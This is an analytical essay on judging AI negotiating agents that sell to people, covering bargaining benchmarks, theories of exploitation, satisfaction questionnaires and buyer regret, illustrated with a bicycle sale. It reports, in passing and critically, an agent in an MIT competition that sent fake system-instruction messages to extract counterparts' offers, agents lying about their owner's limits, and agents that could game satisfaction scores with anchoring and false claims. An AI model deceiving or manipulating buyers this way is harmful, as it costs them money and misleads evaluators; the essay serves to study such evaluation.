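Patience is also hard to observe. Deng and colleagues told some models to be patient and others that they were busy, then inferred from the prices a discount factor of about 0.59 for the patient pairs and 0.28 for the busy ones. By the same method, the $165 bicycle is what Rubinstein's formula gives for two people who both have a factor of 0.23. Any price between $140 and $180 fits some shared factor, so researchers can't use the benchmark to judge a sale unless they have measured patience in some other way.

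### What each side believes

Rubinstein's price and the Nash price both depend on limits that people in an ordinary sale keep to themselves. Miceli-Barone and colleagues therefore calculate two Nash prices. The true one is the midpoint between the actual limits, and the expected one uses each side's beliefs about the other's limit.

One way to calculate an expected Nash price is to average the midpoints that each side expects. Suppose the man thinks the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $100 to $160. His best guess is $130, so he expects a midpoint of $155. The woman thinks his limit is between $140 and $200, so she guesses $170 and expects a midpoint of $135. The expected Nash price is the average of the two midpoints, $145.

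This benchmark is useful for judging how well someone bargained with the information they had. A buyer who settles at $155 has paid what seemed to him an even price, although it is $15 above the true midpoint. The benchmark is less useful for judging whether the seller treated him well, because a seller can influence what he believes. If the agent falsely claims that its owner needs at least $150, he may conclude that her limit is between $150 and $170. The midpoint he expects then rises to $170 and the average to $152.50, so the lie makes a price of $165 look fairer. A researcher can prevent this by using the beliefs buyers held before the chat. Miceli-Barone and colleagues fix the beliefs in advance in their simulations. For example, an uninformed buyer of a kilogram of rice learns only that the seller's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from $1.20 to $2.10.

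### The going market price

We can compare a deal with the market price without knowing anyone's limits or beliefs. Suppose an identical bicycle is on sale elsewhere at a firm $150. The man who paid $165 still has a surplus of $15, but he could have had $30 by buying the other bicycle.

The second bicycle changes the other benchmarks too. The man will no longer pay more than $150, so the zone shrinks from $100–180 to $100–150, and the midpoint falls from $140 to $125. Nash's rule also gives $125, because he can get $30 of surplus without this seller and the two of them share only the remaining $50. The researcher now has to use the man's $150 limit in place of v to calculate the signed distance.

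In Rubinstein's game the price falls only to $150. The man would refuse $157.14, which leaves him $22.86, and buy the other bicycle. So the seller has to drop to $150, but no lower. If he rejected $150 and made a counteroffer, he could gain at most $35 a round later, which is worth $28 to him now, less than the $30 he can have at once. In this game an alternative helps him only if taking it is better than continuing to bargain, whereas under Nash's rule a better alternative always lowers the price he pays.

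| Benchmark | Price | $165 is above it by | Signed distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No second bicycle: | | | |
| Nash, or Kalai and Smorodinsky | $140 | $25 | 0.31 |
| Expected Nash | $145 | $20 | 0.25 |
| Rubinstein, factors 0.9 and 0.8 | $157.14 | $7.86 | 0.10 |
| Rubinstein, factors 0.99 and 0.8 | $176.92 | −$11.92 | −0.15 |
| Identical bicycle for $150: | | | |
| Nash | $125 | $40 | 0.80 |
| Market price, or Rubinstein with 0.9 and 0.8 | $150 | $15 | 0.30 |

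The same sale looks like a gross overcharge when compared with the bottom of the range and a small favour to the buyer when compared with the top. If a study reports only one distance, its choice of benchmark in effect determines whether the buyer appears to have been overcharged.

Goods often have two market prices, one at which people can buy and a lower one at which they can sell. Miceli-Barone and colleagues base their reservation prices on such a pair, since each side can turn to the open market if the talks fail. If a dealer buys a bicycle for $100 and sells it for $180, the "going price" could mean either figure. And if many sellers use the same AI agent, its deals will make up part of the going price, so the benchmark would rise if the agent began to charge everyone more.

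### What people will agree to and what they should agree to

Nash and Rubinstein asked what rational people would agree to. Kalai and Smorodinsky also present their axioms as a description of how players behave. Researchers often use the resulting price both to predict a deal and to judge its fairness, although a predicted price isn't necessarily fair.

Deng and colleagues call the midpoint fair and also expect capable, rational agents to settle there on average. They then treat the fit between their models' prices and Rubinstein's formula as a sign of strategic ability. The fit is reasonable evidence of that, but it doesn't show that the buyers fared well, since an agent that squeezes an impatient buyer down to $3.08 can match the formula perfectly. Liang and Xu call this kind of equilibrium a normative benchmark, but their norm is how well an agent serves the firm that deploys it. They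 leave open whether the other side got decent terms.

One could also defend Rubinstein's split as a standard. A buyer who wants the bicycle today benefits from a quick deal, which a patient seller doesn't need, so perhaps he should pay for the speed. This argument is plausible when he is merely eager, but much less so when he needs the bicycle to get to work on Monday and the seller's patience comes from a line in her agent's instructions.

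### Which baseline is fair?

Philosophers have argued about fair prices for centuries, mostly in debates about exploitation, or taking unfair advantage of someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) covers the main positions, and each corresponds to a different benchmark for the bicycle.

The case for equal division is that neither person could have produced the $80 alone. Either could have refused, so neither has an obvious claim to more than half. The political philosopher Brian Barry gave a related argument for Nash's solution. He argued that two people choosing an arbitrator will each reject any candidate they expect to give them less than they could get by bargaining directly, so the only arbitrator acceptable to both is one whose decisions come close to Nash's solution.

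The best objection to this measure is the case of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. Nearly everyone would say that the seller took advantage of her. But if she values her life at $1 million and the water cost the seller almost nothing, she receives 99.9 per cent of the surplus. The midpoint price would be about $500,000, so her signed distance is −0.499, almost as favourable to the buyer as the measure allows. Few current theories of exploitation rely on equal division, partly because of cases like this one.

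The same problem arises in a milder form with bicycles. Three buyers value a bicycle at $300, $180 and $150. If an AI seller worked out how badly each buyer wanted it and charged them $200, $140 and $125 respectively, its distance from a fair split would be zero in every deal. That is the best possible score, even though the buyer who needed the bicycle most would pay the most.

Nash's solution also takes the buyer's and seller's circumstances as given. *Exploitation* gives the example of a tourist who must sell her phone at once because her hotel room was burgled. With time she might get $1,000 for it, but today she would accept $100, and the only available buyer would pay $200. Nash's rule sets the price at $150, which splits the gain evenly, even though the price is that low only because of the burglary.

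A competitive price avoids this because it doesn't depend on how desperate one person is. Thomas Aquinas appears to have equated the just price with the prevailing market price, and John Locke did so explicitly. Locke argued that if anchors usually sell for £100, it is unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 just because he will have to pay. By this standard, an AI seller may not charge a buyer more for sounding anxious, and $165 is $15 too much for a bicycle that sells for $150 elsewhere.

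The weakness of this view is that a market price can itself reflect hardship. Locke accepted that a merchant could charge far more for corn in Dunkirk, where there was a near famine, than in Ostend, if people could afford it. If the merchant charged less, speculators would buy the corn and resell it, and merchants who couldn't make up their losses elsewhere would stop trading. High prices may therefore be useful in a famine, but a hungry buyer might still deny that they are fair.

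The philosopher Alan Wertheimer tried to repair the standard by using the price that goods would fetch in a hypothetical competitive market where neither side had an information advantage or was under undue pressure. This standard addresses the most worrying things an AI seller can do. An informed buyer would not have paid $165 for the bicycle with the cracked frame, and one who was not under pressure would not have raised his offer because of an invented rival.

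It is less clear how much the imaginary buyer should know. If he only has to know the bicycle's condition, he would accept any price up to $180, so the test sets a maximum price but doesn't determine how to share the gain. If he also has to know that the seller would take $100, he can hold out for much less, but sellers don't normally have to disclose that. People can also earn a fair living from knowing more than their customers, as professors do. Pressure isn't always unfair either. A sandwich seller has done nothing wrong if a customer will pay more because he forgot his lunch.

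According to Kuyumcuoğlu's *Reassessing the Exploitation Charge*, Ruth Sample makes the more basic objection that Wertheimer never explains why the market price should count as the fair one. Competition may stop a seller from exploiting one buyer's weakness, but the price everyone pays could still be unfair.

Some people would drop the benchmark and say that a voluntary and honest deal needs no further test. Their best argument is what philosophers call the non-worseness claim. If the seller was free not to sell, both sides agreed, both gained and nobody else was harmed, then the sale cannot be morally worse than no sale. People don't blame someone for staying at home after a storm, so it seems strange to blame someone who drives to the disaster area and sells generators at a high price to people who are glad to have them. On this view, $165 and $179 are both acceptable prices for a sound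 bicycle.

Most theorists of exploitation doubt the claim. The desert hiker is better off with the water than without it, but worse off than she would have been at a fair price, and her complaint rests on the second comparison. Even Matt Zwolinski, whose work on price gouging is the source of the generator example, thinks it is wrong to demand a stranded person's entire net worth in return for a rescue.

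The claim also applies only to sales in which the buyer gained and the agent didn't lie. The man who paid $165 for a bicycle worth $150 to him didn't gain, and the models in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' simulations often misled each other about their limits. A researcher who accepts the claim doesn't need a fair-split benchmark, but still has to measure buyer surplus and check what the agent told the buyer.

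A price can fail one of these tests without the seller being an exploiter. Benjamin Ferguson argues that exploitation also requires the person who gains to believe that the gain wrongs the other side, or to be at fault for not believing it. An owner who leaves the haggling to an AI agent may know neither the buyer nor the price. Whether she is to blame then depends on what she told the agent to do and what she could have expected from it, and the distance from the midpoint measures neither.

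## Questionnaires on how the negotiation felt

A man who pays $165 for the bicycle has the same surplus and is the same distance from the midpoint whether the AI seller answered his questions patiently or brushed him off, so researchers have to ask him how the sale felt. *What do people value when they negotiate?* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu, 2006) introduced the Subjective Value Inventory (SVI) for this purpose.

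Until then, most researchers had looked only at the deal. Curhan and colleagues cite a review of negotiation studies from 1993 to 2002, which found that only 16 per cent measured perceptions or attitudes. Researchers also had no agreed set of questions, which made their results hard to compare.

### Building the questionnaire

Curhan and colleagues first asked people what matters to them when they negotiate. They recruited 43 MIT students, 32 members of the public in Boston and 28 union and management negotiators at a workshop. Each person recalled one personal and one business negotiation from the past year, listed everything that had been important in each, and rated each entry from 1 to 7. Four coders sorted the entries into 20 categories, including the terms of the deal, trust, listening and saving face.

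The terms of the deal came up most often, yet half the participants didn't mention them. People who listed both terms and other things rated the two about equally. For business negotiations, the averages were 5.38 for terms and 5.31 for everything else.

However, people haggling with a stranger over a used bicycle may well care more about the price than about being heard. The researchers defined a negotiation very broadly, as any situation in which someone has a goal and must communicate with another person to reach it. One participant's entry was that their dad had been listening.

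In the second study, 15 members of Harvard's Program on Negotiation sorted 40 cards, two for each category, into as many piles as they liked. For every pair of cards, the researchers counted how many people had put the two in different piles. They then used cluster analysis, which groups items by how close together they are, and found four groups of feelings, about the outcome, the self, the process and the relationship. Process and relationship were close enough to form a larger group, which the researchers called rapport.

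The third study turned these groups into a questionnaire. Curhan and colleagues drafted more than 60 questions, tried them on 141 business students at Berkeley and kept four for each group. They then tested the four-group structure on 272 business students in Los Angeles. Half answered the questions about a salary negotiation they had just role-played in class, and the other half about a real negotiation. In both halves, the four-group structure fitted the answers better than a single overall factor or a version that merged process and relationship.

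| Subscale | One of its four questions | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Did you feel like you forfeited or "lost" in this negotiation? | 0.86 |
| Self | Did this negotiation make you feel more or less competent as a negotiator? | 0.63 |
| Process | Do you feel your counterpart(s) listened to your concerns? | 0.85 |
| Relationship | Did the negotiation make you trust your counterpart(s)? | 0.88 |

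People answer each of the 16 questions on a scale from 1 to 7 or mark it as not applicable. For two questions, about losing and about losing face, a high answer is bad, so the researcher subtracts it from 8. A 2 for having "lost" therefore becomes a 6. Each subscale's score is the average of its four answers.

Copies of the questionnaire use different scales. A course handout of Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu's *Subjective Value Inventory (SVI)* (2005) has a scale from 1 to 5. A score of 4 is three-quarters of the way up that scale but only halfway up the original, so a study needs to state which scale it used.

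Reliability measures how well the answers within a subscale agree, with a maximum of 1. It is lowest for the self subscale, perhaps because someone can be proud of having behaved decently and still feel like a bad negotiator.

The process and relationship scores correlated at 0.83, or about 0.96 after correcting for the imperfect reliability of both subscales (0.83 divided by the square root of 0.85 × 0.88). These students therefore barely distinguished between how the negotiation went and how they felt about the other person. Buyers may separate the two more clearly with an AI seller, since they can feel that a chatbot took their wishes into account without feeling that they have a relationship with it.

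### Feelings are a poor guide to money

In the fourth study, Curhan and colleagues compared students' SVI answers with their negotiation results. They randomly paired 104 MIT business students to negotiate the sale of recycling equipment between two fictional firms. Each student earned points based on the agreed terms and filled in the SVI afterwards.

| Subscale | Correlation with points earned |
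|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.25 |
| Self | −0.06 |
| Process | 0.16 |
| Relationship | 0.05 |

Only the correlation between students' points and how they felt about their outcome was statistically significant, and it was weak. Points accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in those feelings (0.25 squared). A bicycle buyer may be an even worse judge of how well he did, since an ordinary sale has no scoring system.

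The outcome score correlated much more strongly, at 0.76, with whether the result was better than the student had expected. Some of that correlation may only reflect mood, because the students answered both questionnaires on the same occasion. But it makes sense that people judge a price by what they expected to pay. A buyer who expected to pay $180 will be happy with $165, while one who expected to pay $120 may be disappointed with $140.

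Curhan and colleagues also cite experiments in which people who focused on their aspirations got better results but were less satisfied with them. They cite another study, *The Dissatisfaction of Having Your First Offer Accepted* (2002), in which Galinsky, Seiden and colleagues found that negotiators were less satisfied when the other side accepted their first offer immediately. If a man offers $130 for the bicycle and the agent agrees at once, he may wonder whether $110 would have been enough.

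The outcome subscale therefore can't substitute for buyer surplus. If researchers can't find out what the bicycle is worth to the buyer, asking whether he is satisfied with the price won't solve that problem.

### Feelings and later dealings

The SVI was a better predictor than points of whom the students wanted to work with. Weeks after the exercise, they rated three previous counterparts as possible teammates for a task that would count towards their grade. A one standard deviation increase in a student's subjective value went with a 0.42 standard deviation increase in the rating they gave their counterpart, compared with only 0.05 for points. Subjective value also predicted whether students wanted to stay in professional contact, whereas those who had earned more points were, if anything, slightly less keen.

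Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) studied two rounds of negotiation in *The Objective Value of Subjective Value*. People who felt better after the first round earned more in the second, both individually and jointly with their counterpart, even after the researchers accounted for first-round results. First-round feelings, but not first-round earnings, also predicted whether people wanted to negotiate with the same counterpart again.

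These results show that the answers help predict later success in a way that the price does not. They don't prove that good feelings caused that success, because the researchers measured feelings rather than assigning them. Good communication, for example, might lead a pair both to enjoy the first round and to earn more in the second.

The students were also choosing teammates rather than a seller. A buyer might go back to a rude seller for a low price, but few students would want a rude teammate in a task that affects their grade.

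### The MIT competition

Researchers have since used the SVI to score AI agents. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In 180,098 negotiations, they haggled over the price of furniture or negotiated several terms at once for tenancies and job contracts.

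The organisers scored each agent on four criteria:

- how much it gained for itself
- how much the two sides gained together, in the negotiations with several terms
- the subjective value of the agent on the other side
- how few messages it needed

In the furniture sales, an agent's own gain was the difference between the price and its outside option, such as buying the same chair from a used-furniture shop. The subjective value score came from the counterpart's answers. A researcher using the SVI to judge an AI seller would likewise use the buyer's answers.

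Another model, GPT-4.5, rated the instructions for warmth and dominance. Warm agents were friendly and empathetic, while dominant ones were forceful and pushed their own interests. An agent could be both. Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents gained more for themselves, created more joint value and left their counterparts with higher subjective value.

Warmth was profitable in this competition mainly because it kept the other side talking, so warmer agents reached more deals. Among completed negotiations over several terms, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones. More dominant agents got better terms when they reached a deal, but their talks were more likely to fail. If the same holds for human buyers, a friendly agent could earn its owner more without charging each buyer more.

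One agent sent messages that looked like system instructions and tricked its counterparts into revealing their planned offers. It was among the best at gaining value for itself, but in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's subjective value. Another agent analysed its goals and limits before each negotiation. It earned the most points of any agent in the negotiations with several terms and had the second-highest subjective value score, so an agent can do well for itself and still please the other side, at least when there is more than a price to settle.

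All these ratings came from models, which had no money or time at stake. Vaccaro and colleagues compared model ratings with human ones and found a correlation of 0.576. They take this as a sign that their findings also apply when people negotiate.

The correlation is reasonable evidence that models and people roughly agree on which negotiations went well. But it would be just as high if the models rated every negotiation two points higher than people. It also leaves about two-thirds of the variation in human ratings unexplained, and warmth could affect people differently from models. The description of the subjective value score covers fairness, the relationship, the outcome and the process, but not feelings about the self, such as feeling foolish or humiliated, which can be the worst part of a bad negotiation for a human buyer.

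People may also answer differently because they know they are dealing with an AI. Participants in Sondern and colleagues' scenario study expected lower subjective value from an AI counterpart. Since satisfaction depends so much on expectations, a buyer with low expectations could be pleasantly surprised by a competent agent, but he could also be suspicious of everything it writes. A study that compares AI sellers with human ones should therefore record what buyers believed about their counterpart.

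### When a pleasant seller charges more

The main objection to using the SVI for this purpose is that an agent can raise its score by being pleasant while it takes more of the buyer's money. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition agent designed along these lines, Therapist 2.0, which was instructed to put rapport first, listen actively and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at both gaining value for itself and satisfying its counterparts. It also created joint value, so its approach didn't necessarily leave them worse off.

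In a sale with only a price to settle, any extra money for the seller comes from the buyer. Imagine two men who each value the bicycle at $180. One deals with a friendly agent that asks where he plans to ride, comes down from $200 in small steps and compliments him on his haggling. He pays $165 and goes home content. The other gets one-word replies and no answer to his question about the brakes. He offers $130, the agent accepts immediately, and he goes home annoyed and suspecting that he offered too much. Their answers might produce these scores:

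| | Buyer who paid $165 | Buyer who paid $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer surplus | $15 | $50 |
| Outcome | 6.0 | 3.5 |
| Self | 6.5 | 5.25 |
| Process | 6.25 | 3.0 |
| Relationship | 5.75 | 2.0 |
| Average of all 16 answers | 6.1 | 3.4 |

The man who paid $130 gained more than three times as much money, but his scores are lower on every subscale. Even his outcome score is lower, because neither man knows that the seller would have taken $100.

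An agent could raise the scores further without lowering the price. It could mention early that similar bicycles often go for $190, so that $165 is a pleasant surprise, or wait a few messages before accepting an offer it was always going to accept. It could also claim that its owner is barely breaking even, since one question is about the balance between the two sides' outcomes. If a firm rewards its agent for high SVI scores, the agent may learn such tricks, which would make the scores less informative about how buyers fared.

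### How much is a pleasant negotiation worth?

Curhan and colleagues argue that subjective value is worth having for its own sake, and that people knowingly give up money to protect a relationship or to be treated with respect. This is a fair objection to judging the sale by money alone. The man who paid $130 had an unpleasant conversation and came away doubting his own judgment, and a full account of how he fared should include that.

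But avoiding it may not have been worth $35. The SVI can't be used to check this, because there is no rate for converting its points into dollars. An experimenter could estimate one by letting buyers choose between a pleasant agent and a curt one that charges less. If a buyer chooses the pleasant agent when it charges $10 more but not when it charges $20 more, the pleasantness is worth between $10 and $20 to him. If that were true of both men, the one who paid $165 would still be $15 to $25 worse off overall than the one who paid $130.

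Buyers in such an experiment would know how much extra they were paying for a pleasant negotiation. The man who paid $165 did not know he was paying extra, so his contentment is weak evidence that he would have agreed to it. He might feel differently if he learned what the other man had paid, and researchers have separate scales for regret.

The other reply is that good feelings predict later dealings. This gives sellers a good reason to care about the SVI, but it is less clear that it helps buyers. If the contented man comes back next year and pays $165 for a second bicycle, the seller will gain from his loyalty, but he will have paid a total of $50 above the midpoint on the two bicycles.

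More encouragingly, good feelings may help both sides. In the two-round study, people who felt better in the first round also had higher joint gains in the second. A customer who trusts a shop's agent might tell it that he needs delivery, and both could benefit. This is most plausible when there are several terms to settle and the two sides will meet again, and less so when someone buys a used bicycle from a stranger he will probably never deal with again.

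### Reporting the scores beside the price

An evaluator should report the four subscales separately, beside the price and, if possible, the buyer surplus. A single average of all 16 answers could give a patient agent that charges too much the same score as a brusque one that charges a fair price. One overall rating of fairness or satisfaction, as in Project Deal, has the same limitation. Separate scores at least show whether buyers are unhappy with the price or with how the agent treated them.

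Averages across a group of buyers can also hide problems. If half of an agent's buyers are like the man who paid $165 and half are like the one who paid $130, the average price is $147.50 and the average outcome score is 4.75, neither of which looks alarming. It would be more useful to count the buyers who were satisfied with the outcome but paid well above the midpoint, since a charming agent that gets high prices would produce that pattern.

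Buyers who walked away should fill in the questionnaire as well. The course handout from Curhan and colleagues tells people to answer as many questions as they can even if they didn't reach an agreement. Leaving these people out can reverse a comparison between two agents:

| Agent | Average process score of buyers who bought | Average process score of those who left | Average for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
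| Sells to 6 in 10 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Sells to 9 in 10 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 |

The agent that sells to six in ten people looks better if only customers answer the survey, but worse if everyone does. People who left irritated are unlikely to fill in a seller's survey, but the evaluator can still calculate how much their missing answers might matter. If the six customers give an average score of 6.0 and the four who left don't respond, the missing scores could each be anywhere from 1 to 7, which puts the average for all ten between 4.0 and 6.4. That range is too wide to tell which agent treated people better.

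A buyer can give a negotiation high scores even if it fails. A man who would pay at most $90 might have a friendly chat, learn that the seller needs $100, and leave without complaint. He could still give the process a 6. That score helps distinguish him from a buyer who would have paid $180 but gave up because the agent ignored his questions.

Surveying people who did buy is equally important. In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Curhan suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even when the other is cold or disrespectful. A man who needs a bicycle to get to work on Monday may buy from an agent that insults him. The agent's closing rate would still look fine, and researchers would learn how the agent had treated him only from his survey answers.

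The evaluator also has to decide whom the questions are about. The SVI refers to "your counterpart", which could mean the AI agent or the person who owns the bicycle. A buyer might trust the owner but not her software, or the reverse. The man who went to collect Matt Robb's keyboard believed he was writing to Robb, so he would have rated Robb for messages that Robb never saw. The evaluator should tell buyers which of the two to rate, and should report whether buyers knew at the time that an AI was writing.

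## Buyer regret and other signs after the sale

A man who was content when he bought a bicycle can feel differently a week later, once he finds that the frame is too small or hears that a neighbour paid less for hers. Psychologists use "regret" to mean the feeling that one should have chosen differently. Economists and computer scientists use it to mean the calculated gap between what someone got and the best result they could have had. A buyer can feel no regret even when this gap is large, or feel a lot of regret about a price he could not have improved on.

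### Calculated regret

When the buyer was right to buy and only the price is in question, the formula is short:

- calculated regret = price paid − lowest attainable price
- for the bicycle: $165 − $100 = $65

The $65 is also the seller's surplus. The two figures are always equal when the lowest attainable price is the seller's limit, so reporting both adds no information. They differ if the buyer could have paid less than that limit elsewhere. If another seller had an identical bicycle for $90, the buyer's calculated regret would be $75.

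A broader formula also covers people who should not have bought and people who left without a deal:

- calculated regret = best attainable surplus − actual surplus

| What happened (the seller would accept $100) | Best attainable surplus | Actual surplus | Calculated regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values the bicycle at $180, pays $165 | $80 | $15 | $65 |
| Values it at $150, pays $165 | $50 | −$15 | $65 |
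| Values it at $90, pays $105 | $0 | −$15 | $15 |
| Values it at $180, leaves without a deal | $80 | $0 | $80 |

The first two buyers have the same regret, although one gained from the purchase and the other lost. Calculated regret therefore can't replace buyer surplus. But calculated regret does count a lost deal heavily, so an agent can't improve its figures by driving buyers away.

This standard is harsh because hardly any buyer gets a seller down to her exact limit. With an AI seller, researchers who have access to the agent could set a more realistic one by restarting the chat from any point and trying other replies, which nobody can do with a human seller. If the agent usually accepted $130 from a buyer who stood firm and usually refused $120, then $130 would be a reasonable estimate of the best attainable price, and the man who paid $165 would have a regret of $35.

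### Questionnaires about regret

The economist Robert Sugden defined regret as the pain of recognising that "what is" compares unfavourably with "what might have been" (quoted in Biesok and Wyród-Wróbel, 2025). Most research on shoppers' regret builds on the same comparison.

Tsiros and Mittal (2000), in *Regret*, modeled the causes and effects of consumer regret and tested the model in four studies. They first built a measure with several questions and showed that regret is distinct from satisfaction. Satisfaction directly affected people's intentions to buy again and to complain. Regret directly affected only the intention to buy again, and affected the intention to complain only by making people less satisfied. A man who likes his bicycle but thinks he should have bought a different one may therefore never complain, but go elsewhere next time. *Modeling regret effects on consumer post‐purchase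 decisions* reported similar results. Its 125 undergraduates read about a purchase, and those with more regret were less satisfied and more inclined to switch brands, though stated intentions are weaker evidence than actual purchases.

In 2009, Lee and Cotte published a scale for measuring regret after a purchase. Two of its four parts concern the purchase itself, and the other two concern how the buyer decided.

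| Part of the scale | How a bicycle buyer might put it |
|---|---|
| Foregone alternatives | I should have bought the other bicycle. |
| Change in significance | I hardly ever ride, so I didn't need one. |
| Under-consideration | I agreed before I had looked around. |
| Over-consideration | I wasted a whole evening on this. |

As with the SVI, an evaluator should keep the four scores separate, because an agent that rushes buyers might raise the under-consideration score and one that prolongs the haggling might raise the over-consideration score.

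None of the four parts deals directly with paying too much for the right bicycle. Boruah and Goswami proposed and validated a scale of post-purchase regret for online purchases of household appliances and consumer electronics, but shoppers usually buy these at a fixed price. Researchers who study haggling would benefit from adding a direct question. In Kray and Gelfand's *Relief versus Regret* (2009), people in an imaginary job negotiation rated the statement "I regret not asking for a higher salary initially". Buyers would instead rate their regret at not having offered less.

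### When the seller agrees at once

Galinsky and colleagues found that negotiators disliked having their first offer accepted. They tested the effect with a story in which a shop owner invites a customer to make an offer on an Oriental rug. In one version the owner accepts immediately, and in the other the two trade offers before arriving at the same price. People who read the first version were less satisfied, and thoughts about how they could have done better explained the difference. The effect also appeared in a simulated negotiation, and it held even when the people whose offers were accepted immediately got equal or better terms.

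Kray and Gelfand measured regret directly in a similar experiment with 118 MBA students. They all imagined settling on a salary of $100,000 for a job that typically paid about $95,000. For some, the employer immediately agreed to their first figure. The others reached $100,000 after a series of concessions.

| | First offer accepted at once | Agreement after concessions |
|---|---|---|
| Regret, from 1 to 7 | 6.25 | 5.07 |
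| Satisfaction, from 1 to 7 | 3.14 | 4.37 |
| Share of listed thoughts about how to have done better | 59% | 16% |

The salary was the same for everyone, so these feelings came from how the talks went. The gap in regret is probably somewhat inflated, though, because in the version with concessions the candidate opens with a higher figure and comes down, which leaves less reason to regret not asking for more.

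Regret and satisfaction had a correlation of −0.47 in this experiment, so each accounted for only about 22 per cent of the variation in the other. An evaluator who already uses the SVI would still learn something by asking buyers about regret.

The students' regret also depended on whether they thought they were supposed to haggle. Some students first read a passage saying that salary talks are important and that employers judge new staff by them. Women who read it had an average regret of 6.29, against 5.10 for women who didn't, while men averaged about 5.6 in both cases. There were only 42 women, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, a customer who thinks a shop's chatbot is only there to answer questions may pay the listed price without regret because he never thought of making an offer.

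The other side in these experiments was a person, usually an imaginary one. When an AI seller accepts instantly, buyers might conclude that they offered too much, as they would with a person, or they might read less into the speed because software can answer everything within seconds.

### What the buyer never finds out

When a seller accepts an offer instantly, the buyer has a hint that he could have paid less. After normal haggling he usually has no such hint, and he tends to think he did better than he did. Larrick and Wu (2007), in *Claiming a large slice of a small pie*, found in three studies that negotiators underestimate the size of the bargaining zone and so overestimate their share of it.

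*Most People Don't Bargain as Well as They Think They Do* (Medical Xpress, 2007) reports on studies of business students at the University of Chicago, in groups of 156 to 266. Half played buyers for a motorcycle manufacturer and half played sellers for a parts supplier, with 45 minutes to agree on a price. Afterwards they believed, on average, that they had captured 56 to 72 per cent of the available gain. The true average was 50 per cent, because the buyer's and seller's shares add up to 100 per cent. The bias persisted in the third study, even though the researchers paid students for accurately estimating the other side's limit.

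In the bicycle sale, a man with a limit of $180 who pays $140 gains $40, half of the $80. If he were as far off as these students, he would put the seller's limit between $109 and $124, and his calculated regret at $16 to $31 instead of $40.

Larrick and Wu's explanation is that haggling corrects only one kind of mistake. If the lowest price a seller will accept is $100, and one buyer guesses it is $60 while another guesses $140, their average guess is correct. The first buyer offers $60, is refused, and raises his guess. The second offers $140, the seller agrees after a little grumbling, and he believes he guessed correctly. If the first buyer's guess rises to $100, the average becomes $120.

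Program on Negotiation's *A Worse Deal than You Think* explains that a buyer who knew the seller would go lower would have held out for a lower price, so nearly everyone who pays more than the seller's minimum does so without knowing it.

This limits what questionnaires about regret can detect. A buyer who never learns the seller's limit can regret buying the bicycle at all, agreeing too quickly, or passing over a cheaper one he had seen. He can also vaguely suspect that he overpaid, and Tsiros and Mittal found that people can feel regret without any information about a better alternative. But he can't regret a $65 gap that he doesn't know about. An AI seller's customers may therefore report little regret either because it treated them well or because it hid its limit.

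### Telling the buyer about other prices

Researchers can reduce this ignorance by telling buyers what they missed. Novemsky and Schweitzer (2004), in *What makes negotiators happy*, gave 265 people at a train station a story about haggling over an old coin. In every version, the reader was willing to pay up to $110 and got the coin for $80, a surplus of $30. The versions differed in what the reader learned afterwards, and some readers learned nothing more.

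| What the reader learned | Satisfaction, from 1 to 9 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.68 |
| The seller would have taken $70 | 4.73 |
| The seller would have taken $30 | 3.10 |
| A friend paid $100 for a similar coin | 7.31 |
| A friend paid $60 for a similar coin | 4.41 |

The drop from 5.68 to 4.73 could be due to chance, but the other differences from the first row are probably too large to be. The buyer's surplus was $30 throughout, so a researcher could make the same deal look good or bad by choosing which price to reveal.

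A follow-up with 155 students makes it hard to treat such reactions as a test of fairness. The coin again cost $80, and the reader, as the buyer, gained $30. Among readers who heard nothing about a friend, satisfaction averaged 6.04 when the seller's limit was $80, 5.36 when it was $70 and 2.77 when it was $50. Buyers were most satisfied when the seller gained nothing and least satisfied when the gains were split evenly, at $30 each. Novemsky and Schweitzer conclude that learning the seller's limit makes buyers less satisfied because it shows them they could have paid less.

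Buyers' satisfaction after they learn the seller's limits is a better guide to calculated regret than to unfair treatment. Even if an AI seller always settled at the midpoint, many buyers would be disappointed to learn the lowest price it would have accepted.

Both studies used stories, but in another experiment by the same researchers, 188 students bargained in pairs over a used truck. The price they agreed on explained almost none of the variation in buyers' satisfaction. Buyers' beliefs about how well they had done compared with other buyers explained about 23 per cent of it, although nobody had told them what the others paid.

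### Returns, complaints and buying again

Each kind of buyer behaviour after a sale has causes unrelated to the deal, and a bad deal may not change the buyer's behaviour at all, so behaviour is not necessarily more trustworthy evidence than questionnaire answers.

| Behaviour | Why it can occur after a fair deal | Why it can be absent after a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| Return | The bicycle doesn't fit, and returning it is free | The seller refuses returns, or posting a bicycle costs too much |
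| Cancellation | The buyer's plans change, or the seller backs out | The buyer notices the problem only after paying |
| Complaint | Complaining is easy and often earns a refund | The buyer doesn't know that he overpaid |
| Not buying again | He needs only one bicycle | The shop is the only one nearby |

Rates are comparable only between AI and human sellers that offer similar goods on similar terms. If a shop introduces a selling agent and shortens its return period in the same month, a fall in returns is weak evidence of the agent's effect. Researchers also need to record why each deal was cancelled, because the buyer isn't always the cause. In Matt Robb's keyboard sale, the buyer did everything he had agreed to, and the deal failed because the owner knew nothing about it.

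An experimenter can get a clearer answer by offering to undo the deal. A week after the sale, she lets the man keep the bicycle or return it for his $165, and she collects it herself so that the effort of returning it doesn't affect his choice. He keeps the bicycle if it is now worth more than $165 to him and takes the money if it is worth less. By offering buyers different refunds, she can also estimate what the bicycles are worth to them after a week of riding.

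The offer detects purchases that left the buyer worse off, but not those that gave him a poor share of the gain. The man who values the bicycle at $180 has a calculated regret of $65, but he still does best to keep it unless he knows of another one for less than $165. If he can get an identical one for $150, he may return a bicycle he likes and buy that one instead. A buyer may also return his bicycle because he is short of cash.

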